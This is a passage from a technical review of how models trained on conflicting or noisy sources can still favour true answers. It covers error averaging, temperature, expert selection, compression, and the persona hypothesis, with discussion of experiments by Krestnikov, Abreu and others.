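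A Bayesian learner can weaken the assumption that sources are right more often than not on average, but the assumption may still determine what it concludes. The software of Pullin and colleagues starts from what they call a weakly held belief that each rater is right with a probability of about 0.6. Suppose the data show 51 raters in one camp and 49 in the other, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in some order. Because the prior applies to each rater separately, it favours the larger camp by more than a million to one. If the smaller camp is the reliable one, the learner will be almost certain of the wrong answer. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) points to another option, which is to define the ground truth so that workers are right more often than not on average. The assumption then holds by definition, but "true" means little more than what the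 crowd tends to answer.

If errors are random and there are many possible answers, a learner can identify the true answer even when most speakers are unreliable. Suppose each question in the example has 1,000 possible answers and each error is a fresh draw from the 999 wrong ones. Half of all statements still give the true answer, while each wrong answer appears in 0.05 per cent of them. If nine in ten speakers were unreliable, the true answer would still appear in 18 per cent of statements, compared with 0.08 per cent for each wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to the corpus of Abreu and colleagues, because its experts err independently of one another.

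The advantage disappears when errors follow a common rule. With two possible answers they always do, because there is only one wrong answer. With 1,000 answers, they do if everyone who errs follows Dora's rule of naming the next country's capital. The learner then can't tell whether Avelin's capital is Pell or Quint. In the mirror world it is Quint, Dora is honest, and Anna lies by naming the previous country's capital. So the learner has to assume that errors scatter, and many truth-discovery methods do this by assuming that sources don't copy from one another. Some methods try to detect copying from shared mistakes, but recognising a mistake already requires some idea of the truth.

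A few known facts help much more. Suppose the learner has sorted the speakers into camps and then finds out the true answer to one question. If ten speakers from one camp answered it and nine were right, the odds that this is the reliable camp are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. These odds assume the learner is certain of the fact. If it is only 95 per cent sure, they cannot exceed 19 to 1. A second, independent fact that supports the same conclusion raises the limit to 361 to 1. Li, Gao and colleagues also report that even a small set of labelled truths can improve truth discovery.

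*Who's the Expert?* (2022) works out a logical version of the same idea, with one fully reliable source that the learner can identify. Doctors A and B disagree about whether a patient has a condition, so at most one of them is an expert on that condition. The reliable source then contradicts A about another patient, so A is not an expert. An "optimistic" rule, which trusts sources until the evidence rules that out, would then believe B, although B hasn't been proven to be an expert. A model trained from scratch on a synthetic corpus has no such reliable source unless the researcher adds one and gives the model some reason to rely on it. For a fine-tuned model, the facts learned in earlier training may be enough to play the same role.

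Simplicity, the last candidate, fails in the example with two answers. A learner that prefers short descriptions might be expected to choose the truth if the truth follows a short rule and the falsehoods don't, but in this example both take about the same number of bits to describe. If the true answers to 1,000 questions have no pattern, listing either the true or the false answers takes 1,000 bits. If the true answers follow a short rule, the false ones follow the opposite of that rule, which takes only a few more bits to write down.

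Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar obstacle to inferring what people want from what they do. A person's behaviour fits the theory that the person wants R and pursues it with certain biases, but it fits equally well the theory that the person wants the opposite of R and plans in the opposite way. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest program for it, and reversing both parts adds very little to that length. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to choose between the two theories, and they conclude that the observer needs assumptions that cannot come from observation.

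When a question has more than two possible answers, the true and false answers can differ a lot in complexity. The true answers might be sums, while each false answer is an arbitrary number that the learner has to memorise. But a learner that predicts both camps has to store both the addition rule and the list of false answers, so the total description length is nearly the same whichever camp it labels true. The difference in complexity helps it identify the truth only if it also assumes that the truth is simpler. A real network may not have the capacity for both, and could then learn the simpler answers and fail to learn the rest. Krestnikov designed corpora around a related idea about compression, but the experiments did not confirm that compression is the mechanism.

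## Independent errors that a model can average away

A model can be more accurate than every source in its corpus without identifying which sources are reliable. This happens when the sources make different mistakes and the model gives its most likely answer instead of a random one.

Suppose 100 sources write about the capital of Avelin, and each has a 20 per cent chance of getting it right. On average, 20 of them name Pell. If the other 80 all name different cities, Pell beats each of those cities by 20 votes to 1, even though four in five statements are false. A model that predicts this corpus as well as possible gives Pell a probability of 0.2 and each wrong city 0.01. How often it then writes "Pell" depends on the temperature τ, a setting that the person running the model chooses. It changes the probability p(y) of each answer y to

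p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and the model is right 20 per cent of the time, like a source picked at random. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares every probability. Pell then has 0.04 against a total of 0.008 for the 80 wrong cities, so the model is right 83 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.25 the figure is 99.95 per cent. As τ approaches 0, the model always gives its likeliest answer, which researchers call greedy decoding.

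Condorcet's jury theorem describes the same effect among voters. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about a choice between two options, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend this to any number of options. The voters must err independently, and each must be more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one. For example, if each voter has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right option and chances of 20, 20, 20 and 10 per cent of choosing each of four wrong ones, the right option wins outright 36 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 81 per cent with 101 and 98 per cent with 301. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, any accuracy above 1/k is enough, where k is the total number of options. An accuracy of 20 per cent is therefore enough when a thousand cities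 could be the capital, but no better than chance when only five could.

### Chess players who make different mistakes

Maia is a set of nine chess models that predict the moves of human players at different skill levels. Each model plays better than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the model for players rated 1100 to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

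Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a theory and tested it in *Transcendence*. They call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of its sources. Their theory assumes that all sources write about every question equally often, so the best possible prediction is the average of the sources' probabilities. At temperature τ = 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the sources' scores, which cannot exceed the best one. A low temperature can raise the model's score above the best source's because it works like a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens even with a single source, if that source sometimes gives the best answer and otherwise picks at random. It also happens with specialists who are perfect in their own area and guess everywhere else.

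The experiment used transformers with 50 million parameters, trained on chess games from Lichess. The models received only the moves and result of each game, not the rules or the positions of the pieces. One model trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its cap.

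Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Across 100 games by the model with a cap of 1000, low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, since a vote removes blunders few other players would make.

The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, which fits this explanation. However, they compared only three groups, and they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle game. Maia offers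 some independent evidence that players share mistakes, because even when a player makes a terrible blunder, it predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

Nobody controls how chess players err, but Abreu and colleagues could control their experts' errors by using a fictional knowledge graph. The graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. At a coverage of 0.2, each expert has correct versions of about 10,900 facts and corrupted versions of the other 43,600.

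In each experiment, Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million of the experts' paragraphs, or about 400 for each entity. The experts contribute equally to this total, so adding experts makes the errors more varied without adding any text. They tested the model by giving it a sentence without its last entity, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", and counted the answer as correct only if it exactly matched the original graph.

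With 100 experts at a coverage of 0.2, the model got more than 80 per cent of the facts right under greedy decoding. At a temperature of τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20 per cent. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the entire gain comes from the decoding method. This gain only requires the model to represent the relative frequency of the answers, not truth or reliability.

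The number of experts matters because each one repeats the same error in every paragraph. More text from a single expert would not help, although it would with Zhang's random guesser. With ten experts, at least two are right about a given fact only 62 per cent of the time. If only one is right, the true answer may be one of ten answers with a single vote each. With 100 experts, at least ten are right about all but roughly one fact in 400, and ten votes are usually enough to win if the errors scatter widely.

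A perfect vote count would therefore be right nearly every time for types with many entities. The model may lose accuracy because wrong answers coincide more often for types with few entities, or because it memorises the votes imperfectly. Greedy decoding also differs from a vote on whole answers, because it picks the most likely token at each step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that low temperature favours tokens with several unlikely continuations over tokens with a few likely ones. Suppose the correct capital, Pell, has a probability of 20 per cent, and 30 wrong capitals that begin with "New" have 1 per cent each. Greedy decoding then starts with "New" and can no longer produce Pell. Many of the invented names in Abreu's graph are long enough for this to matter.

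### Experts who write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote cannot remove. They propose a second way for a model to outperform its sources, called skill selection, which works if people write mostly about what they know. The model then mostly imitates lawyers when it predicts text about law and cryptographers when it predicts text about codes.

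They derive a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_a and r_b be their probabilities of answering a given question correctly, and let g_a and g_b be their shares of the text about it, which add up to 1. At τ = 1, the model is right with probability g_a r_a + g_b r_b. To beat a on average over all test questions, it needs E[g_b(r_b − r_a)] > 0, where E stands for that average. To beat b, it needs E[g_a(r_a − r_b)] > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

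E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

For a model to be right more often than the experts it learns from, the expert who knows more about a question must generally also write more about it. Suppose half the questions concern law and half concern codes. A lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 10 per cent in the other, so each answers half of all questions correctly. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, the model is right 74 per cent of the time, even without lowering the temperature. If both write equally about everything, it is right only 50 per cent of the time.

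The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, b is right 50 per cent of the time, and a writes 80 per cent of the text, the condition holds. But the model is right only 82 per cent of the time, so a is still more accurate than the model.

In the experiment, the parameter α controls how closely experts keep to what they know. Abreu and colleagues varied α from 0.8 to 1, used coverages of 0.01 and 0.1, and trained for ten passes over a million paragraphs. Accuracy rose with α. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect at both coverages, even though each expert knew only about 545 of the 54,500 facts at the lower coverage.

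The model could benefit from averaging as well as selection, because the generator corrupts each expert's facts separately and Abreu and colleagues describe no step that gives several experts the same false belief. The experiment therefore does not show that selection alone can overcome shared misconceptions. To see how much this matters in a simplified case, suppose each of 100 experts knows a different 1 per cent of the facts and is wrong about the rest. Whenever a fact comes up, the one expert who knows it always writes it correctly, and each of the 99 others writes a false version with probability 1 − α.

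| α | False statements per true one | Share of statements that are true | Likeliest answer if all errors differ | Likeliest answer if all 99 share one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1% | Tie | False |
| 0.8 | 19.8 | 5% | True | False |
| 0.95 | 4.95 | 17% | True | False |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | True | True, barely |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | True | True |

Even a modest preference for familiar topics puts the true answer ahead when the sources make different errors. If the 99 others share an error, the true answer comes out ahead only if they almost never write about what they don't know.

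Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer because they combined facts from two experts' areas, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. In this test the experts wrote only true facts, and the model was larger, a Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. It answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it could name the intermediate entity first, such as the screenwriter, it got more than 60 per cent right. They note that this step turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows each of the two facts.

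### When sources share a misconception

Suppose instead that 25 of the 100 sources name Quint as Avelin's capital, 20 correctly name Pell, and the other 55 all name different cities. All of them write equally often. At τ = 1 the model is still right 20 per cent of the time, but under greedy decoding it always gives the wrong answer, "Quint", so lowering the temperature has made it less accurate than its sources. More sources of the same kind would only make the wrong result more certain, and selection can't help because the informed sources write no more than the others.

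An image classifier can learn to label images correctly even when the correct label is only slightly more common in its training data than each wrong one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. For each digit, the correct label appeared about 10.9 per cent of the time and each wrong label about 9.9 per cent, yet the network was right on 91 per cent of clean test images. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the noise towards particular wrong labels, performance held up until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

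Language models also learn a falsehood that many texts share. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models on general-knowledge questions, each with one fixed wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10 per cent of the training statements were false, the models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. These models had the advantage of earlier training on ordinary text. Krestnikov trained from scratch, and when solutions that followed one false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution to the correct one in 90 per cent of pairs.

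Majority votes among trained models also fail when the models share errors. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

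Selection can also favor less accurate sources. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the people who talk most about a topic are sometimes the least accurate, and gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. Most text about the character traits of Virgos comes from people who believe in astrology, and when Cunningham asked GPT-4 for those traits, it listed them as fact. With this kind of selection, the average in the two-expert condition is negative, and at τ = 1 the model is less accurate than the average of its two sources.

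## Random errors against consistent false rules

A model that gives its likeliest answer repeats a falsehood whenever that falsehood is more common than the truth. If the two are equally common, any preference for the truth must have a cause other than frequency. Krestnikov proposed that this cause is simplicity. Correct solutions to mathematical problems all follow the same rules, while random errors follow none, so a model needs less information to represent the correct ones. The first version of the study reported strong evidence for this explanation, but the latest version uses a better measure and withdraws several of the original claims.

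The main corpus pairs each problem's correct solution with a false one. In one version the false solutions contain random errors, and in another they contain coherent errors, which follow a single false rule for each type of problem. The models are transformers with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on one version or the other, with four runs from different random starting weights at each size.

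### Why pair accuracy misleads

The first version compared solutions in pairs. Given a problem, the model assigns a probability to the correct solution and to a false one. Pair accuracy is the share of problems for which the correct solution gets the higher probability. Random picking would give 50 per cent, so anything higher looks like a preference for the truth.

Random errors can take many forms. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are correct and the errors in the rest take 12 equally likely forms. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each false one about 4 per cent. The correct solution is then more probable than any false one, so pair accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the model gives errors half the total probability. When all errors follow one rule, the same kind of model gives the correct and false solutions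 50 per cent each, and pair accuracy is about 50 per cent. A large difference in pair accuracy between random and coherent errors can therefore appear in models that have no preference for correct solutions.

The latest version adds up the probabilities of all the false solutions instead. For each problem, the aggregate share is

share = P(c) / (P(c) + Σ P(f))

where c is the correct solution and the sum runs over every false solution f that the generator could have written for that problem. Copying frequencies now gives 50 per cent whether errors take one form or twelve. This is the null, the value to expect from a model without a preference. It stays the same if the model has memorised which error went with which problem, because one false solution then gets the whole 50 per cent and the others get nothing.

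The following invented models show how far the two measures can differ:

| What the model does | Correct solution | Each false solution | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies frequencies, 12 possible errors | 50% | 4.2% | 100% | 50% |
| Expects an error 70 per cent of the time, 12 possible errors | 30% | 5.8% | 100% | 30% |
| Cannot tell the 13 solutions apart | 7.7% | 7.7% | About 50% | 7.7% |
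| Copies frequencies, one false rule | 50% | 50% | About 50% | 50% |

The aggregate share has weaknesses too. A model that is bad at mathematics gets a low share because the possible errors outnumber the correct solution, as in the third row. The share can also be too high, because it ignores any solution that is neither correct nor on the list of possible errors. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the correct solution, 35 per cent to errors on the list and 15 per cent to errors that the generator never makes. Its share is 59 per cent, although it assigns half its probability to errors and is just poor at predicting which ones the generator makes.

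### A small preference in the 86-million-parameter model

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model had an aggregate share of 59.0 per cent and a pair accuracy of 87.4 per cent, which is about four times as far from 50 per cent. The preference at this size appears on two corpora.

The three smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus. The gaps Krestnikov reports between the two measures put these models' aggregate shares at roughly 12, 22 and 36 per cent. These values are far below the null, but they probably reflect weak mathematics more than a preference for false solutions. On the new measure, only one model size shows a preference for correct solutions on the main corpus, which is too little to establish a trend. In the first version, pair accuracy rose steadily with size, from 65 to 85 per cent, which looked like a preference for truth that grows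 with scale.

The aggregate share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent against one coherent rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to length, since the false solutions are on average 0.58 characters shorter and each character is one token. A model multiplies the probabilities of a solution's tokens to get its overall probability, so every extra token lowers it. If an extra character has a probability of 0.9, an even split becomes 47 to 53.

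Among problems whose two solutions are equally long, the share was 46.7 to 49.3 per cent, so length explains some of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it. The equal-length figure was 49.3 to 49.9 per cent on a second corpus, where each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. When tokens could span several characters, the smallest model's pair accuracy against the coherent rule rose from 43.5 to 49.3 per cent, which also fits the length explanation.

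Further runs at 86 million parameters added more random errors for each correct solution. The null falls accordingly, to one third with two errors and one fifth with four:

| False solutions per correct one | Null | Aggregate share | Aggregate share, equal lengths | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

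The first row is below 59.0 per cent because this test includes problems whose solutions coincide with those of other problems. With four errors per correct solution, the model gives the errors almost two thirds of the probability, although a pair accuracy of 76.3 per cent would suggest that it favours the truth. It still gives correct solutions more probability than their frequency warrants, and this excess does not shrink as errors become more numerous. However, each row is based on only two runs.

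Rolnick and colleagues also added wrong labels while keeping the number of correct ones fixed, and found that losing correct examples hurt image classifiers more than gaining wrong ones. Their networks needed more correct examples as the noise grew. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, they needed about 2,000 correct examples with ten noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. But classification accuracy depends only on which label the network rates most likely. Like pair accuracy, it can be high even when the correct answer is more likely than any single error but less likely than all the errors combined.

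### Two tests that the compression explanation failed

If a model gives a text probability p, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction allows better compression. The minimum description length principle favours the model with the smallest total number of bits for the model and the data encoded with it. One short set of rules covers all the correct solutions, whereas each random error needs bits of its own. A single false rule, however, is about as short as a true one. Krestnikov inferred that a model should favour the truth only when the errors take longer to describe.

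The first test used several false rules for each type of problem, and the generator chose one at random for each problem. Every rule is short, but recording which of N rules applies takes log₂ N extra bits per problem, which is 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 for ten. In the smallest model, pair accuracy rose from 46.6 per cent with one false rule to 77.6 per cent with two, then to 82.8, 84.8 and 88.3 per cent with three, five and ten. The paper's first version presented the jump from one rule to two as its most revealing result.

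A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training data would show the same jump. With two false rules, the correct solution has a probability of 50 per cent and each false one has 25 per cent, so the correct one is the most likely. With ten rules, each false solution has only 5 per cent. The figure for ten rules is also higher than the 79.5 per cent for fully random errors. This is odd if the result depends on the number of bits, because random errors should take at least as many bits to describe. The latest version of the paper reports this experiment as a negative control, no longer as evidence for compression.

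The other test used a series of corpora in which the false answers take progressively more bits to describe. If compression caused the preference, the aggregate share should rise along the series. The results did not match this prediction, and this test too is now a negative control. The corpus with the shortest description was an exception, possibly because the model can learn a very short rule. In that case, whether this particular model can predict the false answer matters much more than how many bits a perfect compressor would need.

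An earlier version also measured compressibility directly with gzip, a common file compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This is weak support because pair accuracy has the flaw described above, and the condition with the largest compression gap, an invented world described in English sentences, had a pair accuracy of only 57.7 per cent. Gzip also works by shortening repeated strings, not by finding rules of algebra, so it does not measure how compactly a transformer could represent such a rule.

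### False answers that a model can learn to predict

Researchers can test predictability more directly by changing the selector, the rule that picks which of the ten offsets in a fixed table the generator adds to a true product. A model can learn a simple selector but not a hash, so varying the selector changes how predictable the errors are while the number of offsets stays the same.

In an experiment on models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov found that the aggregate share shifted against the correct solutions when the selector was learnable. This result fits the compression explanation better than any other in the latest version, because a learnable selector makes the falsehoods much easier to compress.

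It still does not confirm that explanation. The corpora with and without learnable selectors were not otherwise matched, so another difference between them may have contributed. The share also fell below 50 per cent, for unresolved reasons. A false rule with a table and a selector is no shorter than ordinary multiplication, so compression would predict at best a tie. The models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters also trained for only 0.44 of a pass through their data. The latest version therefore reports the shift as a measurement and offers compression as one interpretation.

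A more modest interpretation is that a model that has not learned the selector puts some of its probability on errors the generator never makes. The aggregate share leaves these errors out, so it rises. Once the model learns the selector, that probability moves to the actual false answer and the share falls. This effect of predictability would be real, but it would not require the model to favour the truth.

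Krestnikov also studied predictability by adding a step to each solution that checks the result. For example, a solution might multiply 14 by 6 and then divide the product by 6. The correct product, 84, leads back to 14, but if a false rule gives 91, the check gives about 15.17. The false rule may be simple, but the result of a failed check depends on the details of the problem.

With these checks, the smallest model had a pair accuracy of 70.9 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent on the same types of task without them. Each problem has only one false solution, so the generator does not split the errors into many forms, but the model may. If it cannot work out the result of a failed check, it has to spread its probability over many possible results and gives little to the actual one. There is no aggregate share for this experiment that could show whether this happens.

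The effect varied greatly with the type of check. An earlier version gives a pair accuracy of 95.8 per cent for reversed arithmetic and 89.9 per cent for factoring, but 53.4 per cent for derivatives and 34.8 per cent for tangent lines. The tangent-line check is only approximate, so even a correct solution leaves a small discrepancy, which can hide the false rule. Overall pair accuracy also fell as model size increased, to 64.2 per cent at 12 million parameters and 60.5 per cent at 86 million. The latest version draws no conclusion from this decline, because the gap between pair accuracy and the aggregate share shrinks in larger models anyway.

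### Frequency decides between two consistent rules

When the falsehoods follow one rule, each problem has a single false solution, and pair accuracy at least gets the direction of a preference right. Krestnikov varied the mixture in the corpus where each problem appears once, using the smallest model:

| Correct to false solutions | Pair accuracy, one false rule | Pairs in which the model prefers the false solution |
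|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 40 to 60 | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| 30 to 70 | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| 20 to 80 | 9.6% | 90.4% |

A modest majority of false solutions is enough to make the model assign them a higher probability than the correct ones in most pairs. Pair accuracy does not measure the size of the difference. A model that gave every correct solution a probability of 40 per cent and every false one 60 per cent would have a pair accuracy of zero, so the 27.8 per cent in the second row is compatible with fairly even probabilities. The table does show that correct solutions have little advantage once a consistent falsehood is more common.

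Random errors seemed to behave very differently from consistent false rules. The paper's first version reported a pair accuracy of 67 per cent when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by nine to one, and concluded that compressibility can override frequency. The latest version reports 59.9 per cent after a new evaluation and no longer treats the figure as evidence of a preference. With nine false solutions for each correct one, and errors that take 12 equally likely forms, the correct solution has a probability of 10 per cent and each error 7.5 per cent. A model that copies frequencies would therefore always rank the correct solution first, for the same reason that independent errors cancel out in a vote.

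### Replacing names in Wikipedia

Mathematics has unusually clear rules, so Krestnikov also tried the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs with altered names. Coherent alterations replace a name with the same substitute everywhere, while random ones use any other name of the same type. Each training corpus is half original paragraphs and half altered ones.

Models preferred the original in 69.5 to 71.5 per cent of pairs when the replacements were random, and in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent when they were coherent. The first version presented this as the mathematical result carrying over to real text. But a paragraph with several names has an enormous number of random variants, each very rare, so a model that copied frequencies would prefer the original almost every time. A figure of about 70 per cent is therefore not evidence of a preference.

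An attempt to compute the aggregate share on this text also failed. It used 468 paragraphs with one name each, for which every possible replacement could be listed, an average of 2,764 per paragraph. As a check, Krestnikov trained further models on unaltered paragraphs only. Their shares should have been close to 100 per cent but were between 1.7 and 5.6 per cent. With 2,764 wrong names, even a model that assigns the right name 100 times the probability of the average wrong one has a share of only 3.5 per cent. The models trained with random replacements had shares of 1.6 to 4.0 per cent, but nothing about their preferences can be inferred from these figures.

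The measure worked better for coherent substitution, where each paragraph has only one false version. On paragraphs whose two versions have the same length, the models trained on unaltered text had shares of 69 to 72 per cent, so the test can detect a preference for the original names. The models trained on the mixture averaged 52.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points across eight runs. This is consistent with no preference, but only 25 paragraphs had versions of the same length.

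### What the models write

A ranking of given solutions does not show what a model produces on its own. Krestnikov therefore had each model solve 500 problems with greedy decoding, and a computer algebra program checked the answers:

| Parameters | Correct after training with random errors | Correct after training with one false rule per problem type |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 30.5% | 20.8% |
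| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.6% |

Random errors do less damage than coherent ones at every size, including the three sizes at which the aggregate share shows no preference for the truth. These results are compatible because greedy decoding can produce the correct solution as long as it is more likely than each alternative. A skilled model that copied frequencies would always write the correct solution when errors are random, but would be right only about half the time with one false rule, because the two solutions would tie.

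At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, so neither figure in the table's last row can be very high. It solved 79.5 per cent of the differentiation problems, 70.4 per cent of the factoring problems and 61.0 per cent of the equations. The model trained with coherent errors solved 56.5, 38.3 and 45.7 per cent, which is close to an even split between a true and a false rule. The averages over these three tasks are about 70 per cent with random errors and 47 per cent with coherent errors. The average with random errors is well short of 100 per cent because the model still makes mistakes of its own.

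This difference matters to people who use such a model, whatever its cause. But it is only weak evidence about the cause, because having errors split among many forms is enough to explain it.

### Is the truth easier to compress?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more precise account of when simplicity should matter. For a predictor p trained on N examples, the cost that an ideal compressor minimises is

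L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that it wastes compared with the best possible prediction. Suppose a crude predictor takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.20 bits per example, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. Counting both the description and the wasted bits, the crude predictor has the lower total until 6,000 examples, after which the better one does.

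The predictor that a learner favours may not track the truth. Marty and colleagues discuss a classifier that must tell water birds from land birds and can use the background of the photograph as a shortcut. With little data, it may rely on the background because that cue is simple. With more data, it may use the shape of the bird, but with still more it may use complicated cues that happen to work in the training set and fail elsewhere. In their experiments with altered images of digits, neural networks switched between features in the order that this theory predicts.

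The formula implies that the best possible prediction for Krestnikov's main corpus gives false solutions half of the probability, however messy they are, because half of the solutions are false. With enough data, an ideal compressor would reach an aggregate share of exactly 50 per cent, so a model with a share of 59 per cent predicts its training corpus slightly worse than it could. If the share were 59 per cent for every problem, the average loss per solution would be only about 0.016 higher than the minimum, so training gives the model only a weak signal to correct it.

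Compression can still explain the preference if the model has so far learned the rules of mathematics better than the errors. The preference should then fade as the model learns to predict the errors better. But on the main corpus, only the largest of the four models shows the preference, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The smaller models' weakness at mathematics may lower the share, but the existing measurements cannot separate the two effects.

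The number of steps that an error changes could also matter. In the original experiments, random errors changed one step of a solution, while a coherent rule changed about three. Krestnikov therefore trained the smallest model on random errors that changed as many steps as the coherent rule did. Pair accuracy was 74.5 per cent, against 47.2 per cent for the coherent rule. The number of altered steps is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, but the number of possible errors still could.

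*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) offers separate evidence that the structure of errors matters. In its experiments, transformers learned from written-out calculations, such as additions and searches for a median. They tolerated isolated errors until almost everything was noisy. When an error carried over into later steps, a noise level above 0.5 destroyed performance on every task. The suggested reason is that such errors corrupt more of the text and are therefore harder to ignore. This mechanism differs from compression, and the experiments do not test the truth against an equally common false rule.

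Correct solutions may also be easier to predict simply as text. In an earlier version of Krestnikov's study, models trained only on false solutions still preferred the correct solution in 54 to 60 per cent of pairs. Correct derivations may contain simpler numbers or more regular signs, or the result may come from leftover differences in format and length. A model can therefore show a small preference for correct solutions without having learned the correct rules.

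The evidence for a preference is mainly a nine-point excess at 86 million parameters, the absence of that excess when the errors follow a coherent rule, and the shift with learnable selectors. All of it comes from one author and one family of mathematical corpora, and the attempt to measure the same preference with random replacements in Wikipedia was uninformative. The models in the different conditions also differ in mathematical competence. A model trained with random errors has one consistent system to learn, while a model trained with a coherent false rule has to learn two competing ones. The model trained with random errors may give more probability to correct solutions because it is better at working them out. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare models that solve the problems equally well and differ only in the errors in their training data.

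## Truthful and untruthful groups of speakers

In Krestnikov's main corpora, the problem statement contains no clue to whether a correct or a false solution will follow. Ordinary text often has such clues, because a health agency and a conspiracy site differ in style as well as accuracy. Joshi and colleagues propose that language models separate truth from falsehood by grouping sources that resemble each other, which they call the persona hypothesis.

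### From persona to agent to text

Andreas (2022) had already argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. This alone would give the model many sets of beliefs but no general notion of truth. No author is right about everything, so to form one, the model would also have to connect a source reliable about medicine with another reliable about history. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it can do this if the two sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They give the BBC and the New York Times as an example.

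In their account, text arises in three steps:

persona λ → agent θ ~ p(θ | λ) → text x ~ p(x | θ)

The symbol ~ means that the item on its left is a random draw from the distribution on its right. A persona makes some agents more likely than others, and each agent's beliefs and style make some texts more likely than others. The model receives only the texts and has to infer the agents and personas from them.

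If each source is about equally reliable on every topic, an ideal learner can use an unfamiliar source's statements about medicine to predict what it will say about history. Those statements don't help with this prediction if the generator draws each source's reliability separately for every topic.

The first part of the hypothesis is that models infer the persona from the context, represent it in their activations and continue the text accordingly. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca with questions about popular misconceptions. The second part is that models can do this only if the sources of true text share features. Testing this requires control over the training data, so they used arithmetic instead.

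### Probes that move to other operators

The first test uses the operators that add one constant to x + y in their true reading and another in their false one.

Joshi and colleagues compared two corpora with four speakers each. In one, A and B form a truthful group and C and D an untruthful one. In the other, no two speakers are truthful on the same operator.

The corpora have 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators and cover all pairs of numbers in a range of 100, which makes 320,000 to 800,000 equations. A four-layer transformer, starting from random weights, trained on 70 per cent of the equations. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 512 equations each, or 18 to 46 passes through the training set.

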